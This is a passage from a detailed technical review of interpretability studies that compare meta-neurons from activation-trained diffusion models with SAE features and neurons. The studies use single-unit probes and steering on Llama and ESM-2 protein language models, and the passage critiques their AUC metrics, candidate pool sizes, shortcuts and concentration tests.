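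A small example shows how the 1-D score can rise while the dense score stays the same. Suppose four coordinates each carry a weak trace of a concept. In each one, the averages for positive and negative examples are one standard deviation apart, and the noise is normal and independent. Any one coordinate has an AUC of $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding the four together doubles the separation to two standard deviations, for an AUC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$. Now rotate the axes so that one of them points along the sum. A single coordinate then scores 0.92, and so do all four together. The rotation has localised the concept without adding any information about it. (Hinjos and Urcelay tested directly for this kind of concentration in protein language models.)

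An ordinary linear probe on Llama 8B's activations scores 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best meta-neuron, so a meta-model isn't needed just to detect a concept. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the raw activations leave little room for improvement on these tasks, but argue that 1-D probes are more informative because they show which method localises concepts best. That is reasonable if the aim is to find readable units. However, the procedure uses labels to pick one unit out of 98,304, so it doesn't show that someone without labels could have found it.

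The SAE features do worst even when the probe can use all of them. On Llama 1B, a probe on all 16,384 features scores 0.85, barely more than the best single meta-neuron. Some of their shortfall on 1-D probes may therefore come from information the SAE discards rather than from concepts being spread over several features.

The dense SAE score may also be too low. Kantamneni and colleagues trained SAE probes with a penalty that makes the classifier rely on few features. Luo and colleagues used one that shrinks all the weights in their 1-D probes, and they describe the dense set-up as otherwise the same. The choice of penalty could matter because there are far more features than examples.

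### Probe scores and training compute

If training on activations localises concepts, better-trained meta-models should localise them better. Luo and colleagues tested this on Llama 1B with meta-models of 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks at several points during training. The 1-D scores rose with computation and tracked the fall in the diffusion loss. None of the curves had levelled off by the end of training. Dense probe scores also rose.

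These runs used noisier inputs than the main comparison ($t = 0.5$) and a much narrower search, with only one candidate unit per block, so their scores should not be compared with those in the table of 1-D results.

The improvement within a single training run is the most useful part of this evidence. The network has the same number of units throughout, so a larger choice of units cannot explain it. Differences between the four meta-model sizes are harder to interpret, because the smallest had three candidates per task and the largest had 24.

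Even the rise within a run may be partly due to the method. Luo and colleagues say they anchored the search at the last checkpoint, which seems to mean that they chose the candidate units at the end of training and then scored them at earlier checkpoints. A unit chosen for its performance at the end will tend to look worse earlier, when a different unit may have been the best. Choosing the unit again at each checkpoint would settle this.

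There is a limit to how much more computation can raise single-unit scores on these tasks. The dense probe can use any single unit, so a single unit should not score much higher than the dense probe. On Llama 1B, that leaves about 0.08 to gain.

### The baseball and contradiction units

To see what the winning units respond to, Luo and colleagues ran the Llama 8B meta-model on about 16,000 web documents, each cut to at most 64 tokens, and found the three texts that activated each unit most.

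The baseball unit has an AUC of 0.99. Its three texts are about the first major-league player from Curaçao, a winning run in the ninth inning, and the league commissioner's views on steroids. The task contained only athletes' names, so it is a good sign that the unit also responds to ordinary news reports about the sport. But the suite takes its athletes from three sports, and the negative examples were presumably footballers and basketball players. The score is therefore little evidence of how the unit responds to cricket or chess.

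The contradiction unit is less convincing. Its task is to detect whether the second of two sentences in a prompt contradicts the first. The unit's AUC is 0.74, so when a contradictory prompt is compared with a non-contradictory one, it ranks them wrongly about a quarter of the time. One of its top texts accuses Henry Kissinger of drawing the wrong lesson from the Vietnam War. Another describes the Indian city of Surat as a centre of diamond polishing that also has other attractions. The third is by someone who loves the colour yellow but dislikes yellow pollen on the driveway.

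Luo and colleagues describe the pattern as expressions of disagreement, but "contrast" fits at least as well, since the text about Surat doesn't disagree with anything. In the task, a contradiction is a statement that cannot be true if the first statement is true, so neither description matches it. A unit for contrast could still get a moderate score if contradicting sentences contain more words like "but" and "not".

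The project page by Luo and colleagues shows a third unit, for the opposite task of recognising when one sentence follows from another. Its top texts are an explanation of a diet called the bean protocol, a list of definitions from a ground-engineering firm, and an entry describing a fan website. These look like definitions and descriptions, and a unit for them could plausibly help with the task, but someone who saw only the texts would be unlikely to guess that the concept was logical entailment.

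These examples cover only a few of the 113 tasks. The best units for the other tasks were in various blocks of the meta-model, most often the middle ones. Earlier work also found the most meaningful activations in the middle of image diffusion models.

### What a high score can hide

In the abstract on their paper's conference page, Luo and colleagues claim that meta-neurons "increasingly isolate concepts into individual units", and the summary for general readers describes signals that respond more sharply to specific concepts. But the probes measure only how well a unit detects a concept, not whether it responds to that concept alone.

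The difference matters for these tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the best single SAE feature for each task in Gemma 2 9B, several high-scoring features had little to do with the task's concept. One feature reached an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three tasks about the category of a news article, and 1.00 on a task about whether a text is short. They concluded that it tracked text length.

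Another feature scored 0.82 at distinguishing AI-written from human-written text, but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe uses only the last token, and in that dataset the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A third feature identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, though its description was about strings of numbers.

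Luo and colleagues used the same tasks, so neurons and meta-neurons could score well through the same shortcuts. A unit that responds to length would be an excellent detector on four tasks without isolating any news category. The published averages do not show how much of each method's score comes from such cases.

Another 21 of the 113 tasks are about compound words and phrases such as "social security" and "blood pressure". The neurons Gurnee and colleagues found for such phrases were not exclusive to them, and nobody has reported whether the winning meta-neurons are exclusive.

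A feature can also track something narrower than the concept, such as the English expression for it. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that detected "living room" with an AUC of 0.999 in English. When they translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all.

Bad labels cause the opposite error, making a feature score lower than it should. The best feature for classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical scored only 0.76, partly because some of the dataset's labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models rejected about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the sentences that appeared to be mislabeled, the single feature was right more often than either a probe on 128 SAE features or a probe on the raw activations.

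One could check the exclusivity of the meta-neurons by running them on a broad sample of text and examining everything that activates them, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic feature. Luo and colleagues processed a million tokens to find their examples, but published no such analysis. There is no evidence on control either. The shortfall between the best unit and the dense probe gives some indication of completeness, and it is smaller for meta-neurons than for the alternatives.

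### How even was the comparison?

The two kinds of trained unit came from models of very different sizes. On Llama 1B, the SAE has about 0.1 billion parameters and the meta-model has 3.3 billion. On Llama 8B, the figures are 1.0 billion and 3.4 billion. A wider SAE probably would not have closed the performance gap, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width made almost no difference to probe performance.

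Sparsity is a more serious concern, because SAEs with more active features gave better probes in the same tests. Luo and colleagues used one published SAE per host, and the one for Llama 8B comes from the Llama Scope collection. Kantamneni and colleagues used a Llama Scope SAE of the same width, with an average of 55 active features out of about 131,000. Those 55 have to represent everything about the last token and its context, so they may not include a feature for the concept in question. A less sparse SAE might have scored higher, but nobody has compared the meta-neurons with SAEs across a range of sparsities. A newer SAE design alone would probably not have changed the result, since eight different designs for Gemma 2 2B produced probes of similar quality.

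Measuring features only at the last token may also put SAEs at a disadvantage. A feature for living rooms might activate on the words "living room" and be inactive by the end of the sentence. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The share of tasks on which an SAE probe beat the ordinary last-token probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use earlier tokens. The SAE probes combined 128 features, so the effect on single features could be different.

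The number of units to choose from varied widely.

| Unit | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Llama neuron | 8,192 | 14,336 |
| Meta-neuron | 196,608 | 98,304 |

Separate test data stop a unit from scoring well by luck, but a larger pool of units is still more likely to contain a good one. Luo and colleagues report no noticeable relationship between the number of units and the score. Meta-neurons score much higher than SAE features both for Llama 1B, where the meta-model has more units than the SAE, and for Llama 8B, where it has fewer.

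This is a good answer for SAEs but a weaker one for Llama's neurons, which the meta-neurons outnumber by 24 to 1 on Llama 1B and about 7 to 1 on Llama 8B. As a rough guide, suppose that the amount by which each unit separates the classes is drawn from one normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws then grows approximately in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$. On Llama 8B, going from 14,336 units to 98,304 would increase the best separation by about 10%, raising an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84. On Llama 1B, going from 8,192 to 196,608 would raise an AUC of 0.79 to about 0.83.

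Under these assumptions, the larger pool of meta-neurons could explain somewhat less than half of their lead over neurons on Llama 8B and most of it on Llama 1B. The true effect of pool size may be smaller, because real units are not independent draws and many could be near-copies of one another. Repeating the test with a random 14,336 of the meta-neurons would measure this effect.

The neurons also came from only one layer of Llama, while the meta-neurons came from every block of the meta-model. Llama 8B has 229,376 neurons in the 16 layers up to that layer, more than twice the number of meta-neurons. Some concepts may have a cleaner neuron in an earlier layer, and including those neurons would make a stronger baseline that needs no training.

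### How AUC treats sparse units

The choice of metric also affects the comparison. As a hypothetical example, suppose an SAE feature fires on half of the positive examples and on no negatives. Its precision is perfect, because the concept is present whenever it fires. But the positives it misses tie with every negative, so its AUC is only $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$, by the same formula as for features that miss words through absorption.

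A dense unit has some value on every text. If its values for positives and for negatives each follow a normal curve of the same width, with averages 1.6 standard deviations apart, its AUC is 0.87, the same as the average for the best meta-neurons on Llama 8B. A threshold set at the positives' average would catch half of the positives, but about 5.6% of the negatives would also exceed it. In a collection of 10,000 texts, 100 of them about the concept, the dense unit would flag 50 of the right texts and about 550 wrong ones, while the sparse feature would flag 50 right ones and no others.

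The sparse feature is far more exclusive, but its AUC is much lower. The feature misses half the positives, so it is incomplete and some penalty is justified. However, AUC combines failures of exclusivity and completeness into one number, and it gives partial credit for ranking examples to which a sparse unit assigns the same activation.

The SAE average of 0.76 on Llama 8B could come from best features that fire on just over half of the positives and never on a negative, or from ones that fire on many of both. Reporting precision and recall for each winning unit would distinguish these cases, and the calibrated $F_1$ score that Jørgensen and Hansen used would also help. Without such figures, the experiment supports the claim that meta-neurons are better single-unit detectors than these SAE features, but it doesn't show which kind of unit is more exclusive.

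The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper with the same abstract as the February preprint. No independent group appears to have published a detailed critique of the probing experiment or repeated it on another language model trained on ordinary text.

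## The same comparison repeated in protein language models

Hinjos and Urcelay repeated the comparison on a language model that processes proteins instead of text. They chose test examples that rule out some shortcuts that could inflate scores in Llama. They also checked whether the winning meta-neurons contain any information that the SAE features lack.

### Proteins, labels and InterPLM

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 common kinds. ESM-2 is a family of transformers that treat each residue as a token. As *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains, training hides about 15% of the residues and the model learns to predict them from the rest. The study used ESM-2 8M and ESM-2 650M, which have 8 million and 650 million parameters and residual streams of 320 and 1,280 coordinates, respectively.

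The concepts come from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. Its annotations record which residues belong to a known structure or have a known function. One such structure is the zinc finger, a short fold that holds a zinc ion.

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on every layer of ESM-2 8M. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one annotation with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 annotated concepts, and the neurons covered 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, though hundreds still matched individual amino acid types. The annotation matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, while features for single amino acids can easily come from the input alone.

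Simon and Zou's "neurons" are the 320 coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Much of the gap between 2,548 and 46 arises because there are 32 times as many SAE features as coordinates. The 2,548 features are 25% of all SAE features, and the 46 neurons are 14% of the coordinates.

Simon and Zou also calculate F1 in an unusual way, counting a domain (a section of a protein that folds as a unit) as found if the feature activates anywhere inside it. For example, one feature activates at two positions in a type of domain called a tyrosine recombinase. It never activated outside these domains in the test set, so its precision is perfect. But the domains are hundreds of residues long, so its recall over residues is only 0.011 and its ordinary F1 is about 0.02. Counting whole domains raises both recall and F1 to 1.0.

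AUC has no such adjustment. If every residue of the domain counts as a positive, this feature's AUC is $0.5 + 0.011/2 \approx 0.51$, barely better than chance. Hinjos and Urcelay scored units by residue-level AUC, which severely disadvantages narrow features like this one.

### How the study chose concepts and examples

Hinjos and Urcelay fixed their list of concepts before they ran any probes, so they could not favour concepts on which meta-neurons did well. They started with the annotations that were common enough for InterPLM's own analysis, then removed labels for single amino acids, which are trivial to detect, and annotations with fewer than 500 positive residues in the test data. This left 110 concepts, 92 of them domains or motifs.

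For each host, they used the same method as for Llama to train meta-models of several depths on a layer for which InterPLM had released an SAE. For the probes, they used each host's deepest meta-model, which has 24 blocks. The 24-block meta-model for ESM-2 8M has 80 million parameters, ten times as many as its host, and the one for ESM-2 650M has 1.28 billion.

About 98% of the proteins used for probing also appear in UniRef50, the source of the training sequences. Hinjos and Urcelay removed these proteins from the meta-models' training data. Simon and Zou trained their SAEs on random proteins from UniRef50 and do not mention removing the probing proteins, so only the SAEs could have benefited from seeing them in training. Both training sets could still contain close relatives of the probing proteins.

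The probes followed the Llama procedure, except that they read each unit at every residue, so an SAE feature could get credit without being active at the last token.

The negatives are residues from the same proteins as the positives. Otherwise, a unit that responds to a whole family of proteins could be mistaken for a detector of a domain that the family contains. Using the same proteins also reduces errors from missing labels. Simon and Zou found a protein with a motif called a Nudix box that Swiss-Prot had not labelled, so the feature that tracks the motif appeared to have a false positive there. A test that draws negatives only from proteins with a labelled Nudix box would exclude that protein.

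### Scores on the 110 concepts

The table gives the average test AUC of the best single unit, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Unit | ESM-2 8M | ESM-2 650M |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-neuron | 0.903 (0.887–0.918) | 0.932 (0.917–0.946) |
| SAE feature | 0.845 (0.826–0.865) | 0.872 (0.850–0.893) |
| ESM-2 neuron | 0.877 (0.859–0.894) | 0.850 (0.829–0.871) |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 0.833 (0.815–0.850) | 0.872 (0.852–0.891) |

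The best meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 of the 110 concepts at 8M and on 105 at 650M. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Hinjos and Urcelay compared the methods concept by concept, and the meta-neurons' lead over every alternative was statistically significant at both sizes. The lead over SAE features is about 0.06 in each case. (The paper's text puts it at 0.048 for the larger host, which does not match the averages in its own table.)

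Many of the 110 concepts overlap, so they are not independent trials. Six are zinc fingers of the same type or a broader category that includes it, and three are transit peptides, which direct a protein to a part of the cell. But wins on more than 100 concepts at two host sizes are hard to attribute to a few groups of related labels.

ESM-2's neurons beat SAE features at 8M parameters, as Llama's had, but did worse than them at 650M. At the larger size, the best residual-stream coordinate matched the best SAE feature. At 8M, the SAE led the coordinates by only 0.012, although Simon and Zou had found a huge SAE advantage over the same kind of unit using F1. The choice of score affects how SAE features rank. Hinjos and Urcelay acknowledge that they have not run InterPLM's F1 on the full set of concepts, so they cannot claim that the order would stay the same under that score.

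They also acknowledge that meta-neurons had a larger pool of candidates, because they read each one at three noise levels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) and the probe could use any of the readings. By my count from the network's dimensions, the 8M meta-model has 30,720 meta-neurons, which give 92,160 readings, compared with 10,240 SAE features. If the best separation between classes grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$, as in the rough estimate for Llama, a pool of 30,720 would raise the SAE's 0.845 to about 0.86, and a pool of 92,160 to about 0.87. Three readings of one unit are probably similar, so the size of the pool might explain between a quarter and a half of the meta-neurons' lead at 8M.

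Hinjos and Urcelay also tested the units on ten properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight, electric charge and average hydrophobicity. They averaged each unit's activation over all the residues of a protein and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well that average ranked proteins by each property.

| Unit | ESM-2 8M | ESM-2 650M |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-neuron | 0.669 | 0.555 |
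| SAE feature | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| ESM-2 neuron | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 0.478 | 0.373 |

Meta-neurons led clearly in the 8M model, but the SAE was slightly ahead in the 650M model. In the larger model, the SAE did much better on three properties, the meta-neurons did much better on two, and the other five were close. Ten properties are too few to say why the meta-neurons lost their lead. Most of these properties depend on a protein's overall mix of amino acids, so a unit can score well by tracking that mix without isolating a concept a biologist would recognize at a particular residue.

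### What the scores can hide

Drawing negatives from the same proteins rules out one shortcut, but a unit can still score well on a modified amino acid by recognising the amino acid itself. Phosphotyrosine, for example, is the amino acid tyrosine with a phosphate group attached by the cell. The best meta-neuron at 8M detects it with an AUC of 0.993, and the best SAE feature with 0.991. Tyrosine makes up about 3% of the residues in proteins, so a unit that responded equally to every tyrosine would rank phosphotyrosines level with 3% of the negatives and above the rest, for an AUC of $1 - 0.03/2 = 0.985$. Nearly all of either score could therefore come from recognising tyrosine, which is the kind of label that Hinjos and Urcelay had meant to exclude. The same problem affects other chemical modifications in the list, such as acetylated lysines and disulfide bonds between cysteines. It may also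 explain why the SAE did almost as well as the meta-model on this group at 8M, with an average AUC of 0.957 against 0.971.

The test also does not measure whether a unit stays inactive on proteins that lack the concept. Transit peptides lie at the start of a protein. A unit that activated on the first few dozen residues of any protein would separate them well from the rest of the same chain, but it would also activate on thousands of proteins with no transit peptide. The best meta-neuron for chloroplast transit peptides has an AUC of 0.961 at 8M, but either a transit peptide detector or a unit that responds to position could produce that score.

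Some labels can give a good unit a low score. When a protein has several copies of a domain, Swiss-Prot numbers them in order, and the study treats "zinc finger 1" and "zinc finger 2" as separate concepts. In a protein of 500 residues with ten zinc fingers of 23 residues each, a unit that responded equally to every zinc-finger residue and to nothing else would score 207 of the 477 negatives for "zinc finger 1" as high as the positives, so its AUC would be only 0.78. In the 8M results, the best meta-neuron scored 0.980 for the unnumbered label, 0.888 for the first finger and 0.803 for the fourth. The lower scores probably reflect the labels more than the units.

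These problems affect every kind of unit, so they do not explain the meta-neurons' lead, but they make an average of 0.93 weaker evidence of concept isolation.

### Concentration or new information?

A meta-neuron could beat every SAE feature either because the meta-model represents something that the SAE's dictionary has lost, or because the dictionary splits the same information among several features.

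Dividing a concept among several SAE features can by itself give a single-concept unit a large advantage. Suppose ten SAE features each activate on a different tenth of a domain's residues and nowhere else, always with value 1. Each feature has an AUC of $0.5 + 0.1/2 = 0.55$. A meta-neuron equal to their sum has an AUC of 1.0, although it contains no information beyond what the ten features provide.

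Hinjos and Urcelay call this concentration, and they tested for it in two ways on the concepts where the meta-neuron had beaten the SAE. One test asks how much of the meta-neuron's value the dictionary can reproduce:

1. Take the winning meta-neuron and record its value $m$ on many residues, along with the values $f_1, \dots, f_{10240}$ of all the SAE features.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the meta-neuron from the features, $\hat{m} = a_0 + \sum_i a_i f_i$.
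3. On held-out data, compute the share of the meta-neuron's variance that the prediction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (m - \hat{m})^2}{\sum (m - \bar{m})^2}$$

In the example above, $R^2$ would be 1. The median $R^2$ over the real concepts was 0.76 for the 8M model and 0.73 for the 650M model. An $R^2$ of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of 0.87 between the meta-neuron and its reconstruction, so the typical winning meta-neuron is mostly a weighted sum of SAE features.

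About a quarter of the variance remains unexplained. Some of it may be information that the SAE discards, but each meta-neuron also has a nonlinear gate, which a linear regression cannot reproduce. If the probe reads the meta-neuron from a noisy input, as in Llama, some of the variance is also random, and no set of features could predict it. The regression alone does not show whether the unexplained variance matters for detecting the concept.

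The other test addresses that question by letting several SAE features work together:

1. Rank the SAE features by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative residues in the training data.
2. Train a joint probe on the top two features and measure its AUC on the test proteins.
3. If it falls short of the single meta-neuron, repeat with the top 5, 10 and 20.

The table shows how many features the joint probe needed to match the meta-neuron.

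| SAE features needed | Concepts at 8M | Concepts at 650M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| No match with 20 | 10 | 4 |

Twenty or fewer SAE features matched the meta-neuron for 94 of the 104 concepts at 8M and 101 of the 105 at 650M. If the meta-neurons usually outperformed single SAE features because they held information missing from the SAE, adding more features should not have closed the gap so often. This is good evidence for concentration, and more direct than the dense probes on Llama, which could not show how few SAE features would match one meta-neuron.

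The result is also compatible with SAE features that are perfectly exclusive, because concentration improves completeness but need not improve exclusivity. Simon and Zou describe three features for protein kinases, a family of enzymes, that activate at different places around the binding site. At 8M, five SAE features were needed to match the best meta-neuron for the kinase domain. A biologist interested in the parts of the domain might prefer the separate features, while one who wants a single detector for the whole domain would prefer the meta-neuron.

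The two tests can disagree about a single concept, as the following examples show.

| Concept | $R^2$, 8M | Features, 8M | $R^2$, 650M | Features, 650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroplast transit peptide | 0.880 | 2 | 0.839 | 2 |
| Beta strand | 0.770 | 20 | 0.762 | 20 |
| SH2 domain | 0.169 | 10 | 0.523 | 5 |
| Disulfide bond | 0.958 | no match | 0.915 | 2 |

In the 8M model, a weighted sum of SAE features very poorly approximates the meta-neuron for the SH2 domain (which binds phosphotyrosine), yet a joint probe on ten features detects the domain just as well. The meta-neuron may respond to many other things that the features do not track. The probe could also make different mistakes despite matching the meta-neuron's AUC. For disulfide bonds, by contrast, the whole dictionary reproduces nearly all of the meta-neuron's variance, but the top 20 features do not match its AUC. The missing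 signal is probably spread over lower-ranked features.

This is a reason not to treat the ten unmatched concepts at 8M, or the four at 650M, as concepts that can be found only with the meta-model. Most were very close to being matched, with a median shortfall of 0.0035 at 8M and 0.0041 at 650M. The ranking also scores each feature separately, so the top 20 may include near-duplicates and leave out a feature that would have helped. A better choice of features might match some of these concepts with fewer than 20.

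The largest gap at 8M was for active-site residues that accept a proton. The meta-neuron had an AUC of 0.803, and the joint probe scored 0.171 lower, at about 0.63. The best single SAE feature scored 0.715, so the joint probe did worse than one feature from its own dictionary, and its selection must have failed badly. A single coordinate of ESM-2's residual stream scored 0.817, better than the meta-neuron, so the meta-model did not uncover anything hidden here either. At 650M the largest gap was 0.054, for a different concept, and Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that neither gap identifies a concept the dictionary cannot represent. This test cannot rule out that a few of the smaller gaps reflect information the SAE lost.

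### Clamping a zinc-finger feature

Probes measure only correlation, which Hinjos and Urcelay list as a limit of their study. They also steered ESM-2 in two ways, but SAE features were the only single units they used. Their SAE experiment follows one by Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), who tried in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* to make ESM-2 8M generate zinc fingers. They started from random sequences, raised the feature that best recognised zinc fingers, and resampled each sequence 100 times, always from the previous result. Of 180 sequences, three contained a match to a known zinc-finger pattern. Raising two features together gave 24 matches, while the unmodified model and random features gave none. The features evidently had some control over whether zinc fingers appeared, though a single feature had very little.

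Hinjos and Urcelay chose one feature for each of four structures by its F1 score against the Swiss-Prot labels. They held that feature at a fixed value $c$ while ESM-2 filled in a short sequence. Setting $c = 1$ holds the feature at about the highest value it reaches on real proteins. In each of 100 rounds, they hid every residue and drew a new one at each position, then kept the sequence from the round in which the feature was most active. They made 100 sequences for each value of $c$, both with and without the meta-model's correction of the steered activations.

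A feature can detect a motif very well and still be nearly useless for generating it. The zinc-finger feature had the highest F1 of the four, 0.907, but it never produced a complete zinc finger in 1,800 sequences, even at eight times its normal maximum. With the correction, more sequences partly resembled the zinc-finger pattern, but only because they contained extra histidine, one of the two amino acids that hold the zinc ion.

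The procedure makes this motif hard to produce, so the failure does not show that the feature has no effect on ESM-2's predictions. A zinc finger of this type needs two cysteines and two histidines at the right distances apart. The clamp makes some amino acids more likely, but each round draws every position separately, so a cysteine at one position does not make the other three residues more likely in that round. If clamping raised cysteine and histidine to 10% each at every position, four given positions would all be right in only one of 10,000 draws on average. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini found a few matches, possibly because their sequences could build on earlier rounds, though they also used a different check for the motif.

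Helices gave the best result, which Hinjos and Urcelay attribute to helices depending mainly on nearby residues. Without the correction, the share of residues in a helix rose from 0.54 with no clamp to 0.73 at $c = 1$. Some of this increase may come from picking the best sequence, because the clamped sequences were the best of 100 by the feature's own activation, while the unclamped ones came from the last round. Raising $c$ further kept the share between 0.72 and 0.76. With the correction, the share was already 0.77 without a clamp and never exceeded 0.80, so the helix feature added almost nothing.

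The feature for beta strands, which Hinjos and Urcelay count as a failure, shows a clearer response to the clamp. Without the correction, the share of residues in strands rose from 0.029 at $c = 1$ to 0.110 at $c = 5$, with the same selection rule at both values. The effect is small, and the structure predictor had little confidence in these sequences. For coiled coils, in which two or more helices wind around each other, the correction seemed to help, but the detection program counted long single helices as coiled coils.

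Control is easier to show for a simpler pattern. In collagen, every third residue is the amino acid glycine. Simon and Zou took three features that follow this pattern and raised their activations at one glycine. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three residues later. Raising features that detected glycine in general, with F1 scores of up to 0.995, changed the prediction only at the position where they were raised. The features' effects fit what they detect, although Simon and Zou raised the three periodic features together.

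Hinjos and Urcelay suggest clamping a meta-neuron while the meta-model removes noise from an activation, but they leave this to future work. In ESM-2, as in Llama, no one has yet tested whether changing a meta-neuron changes the concept it detects.
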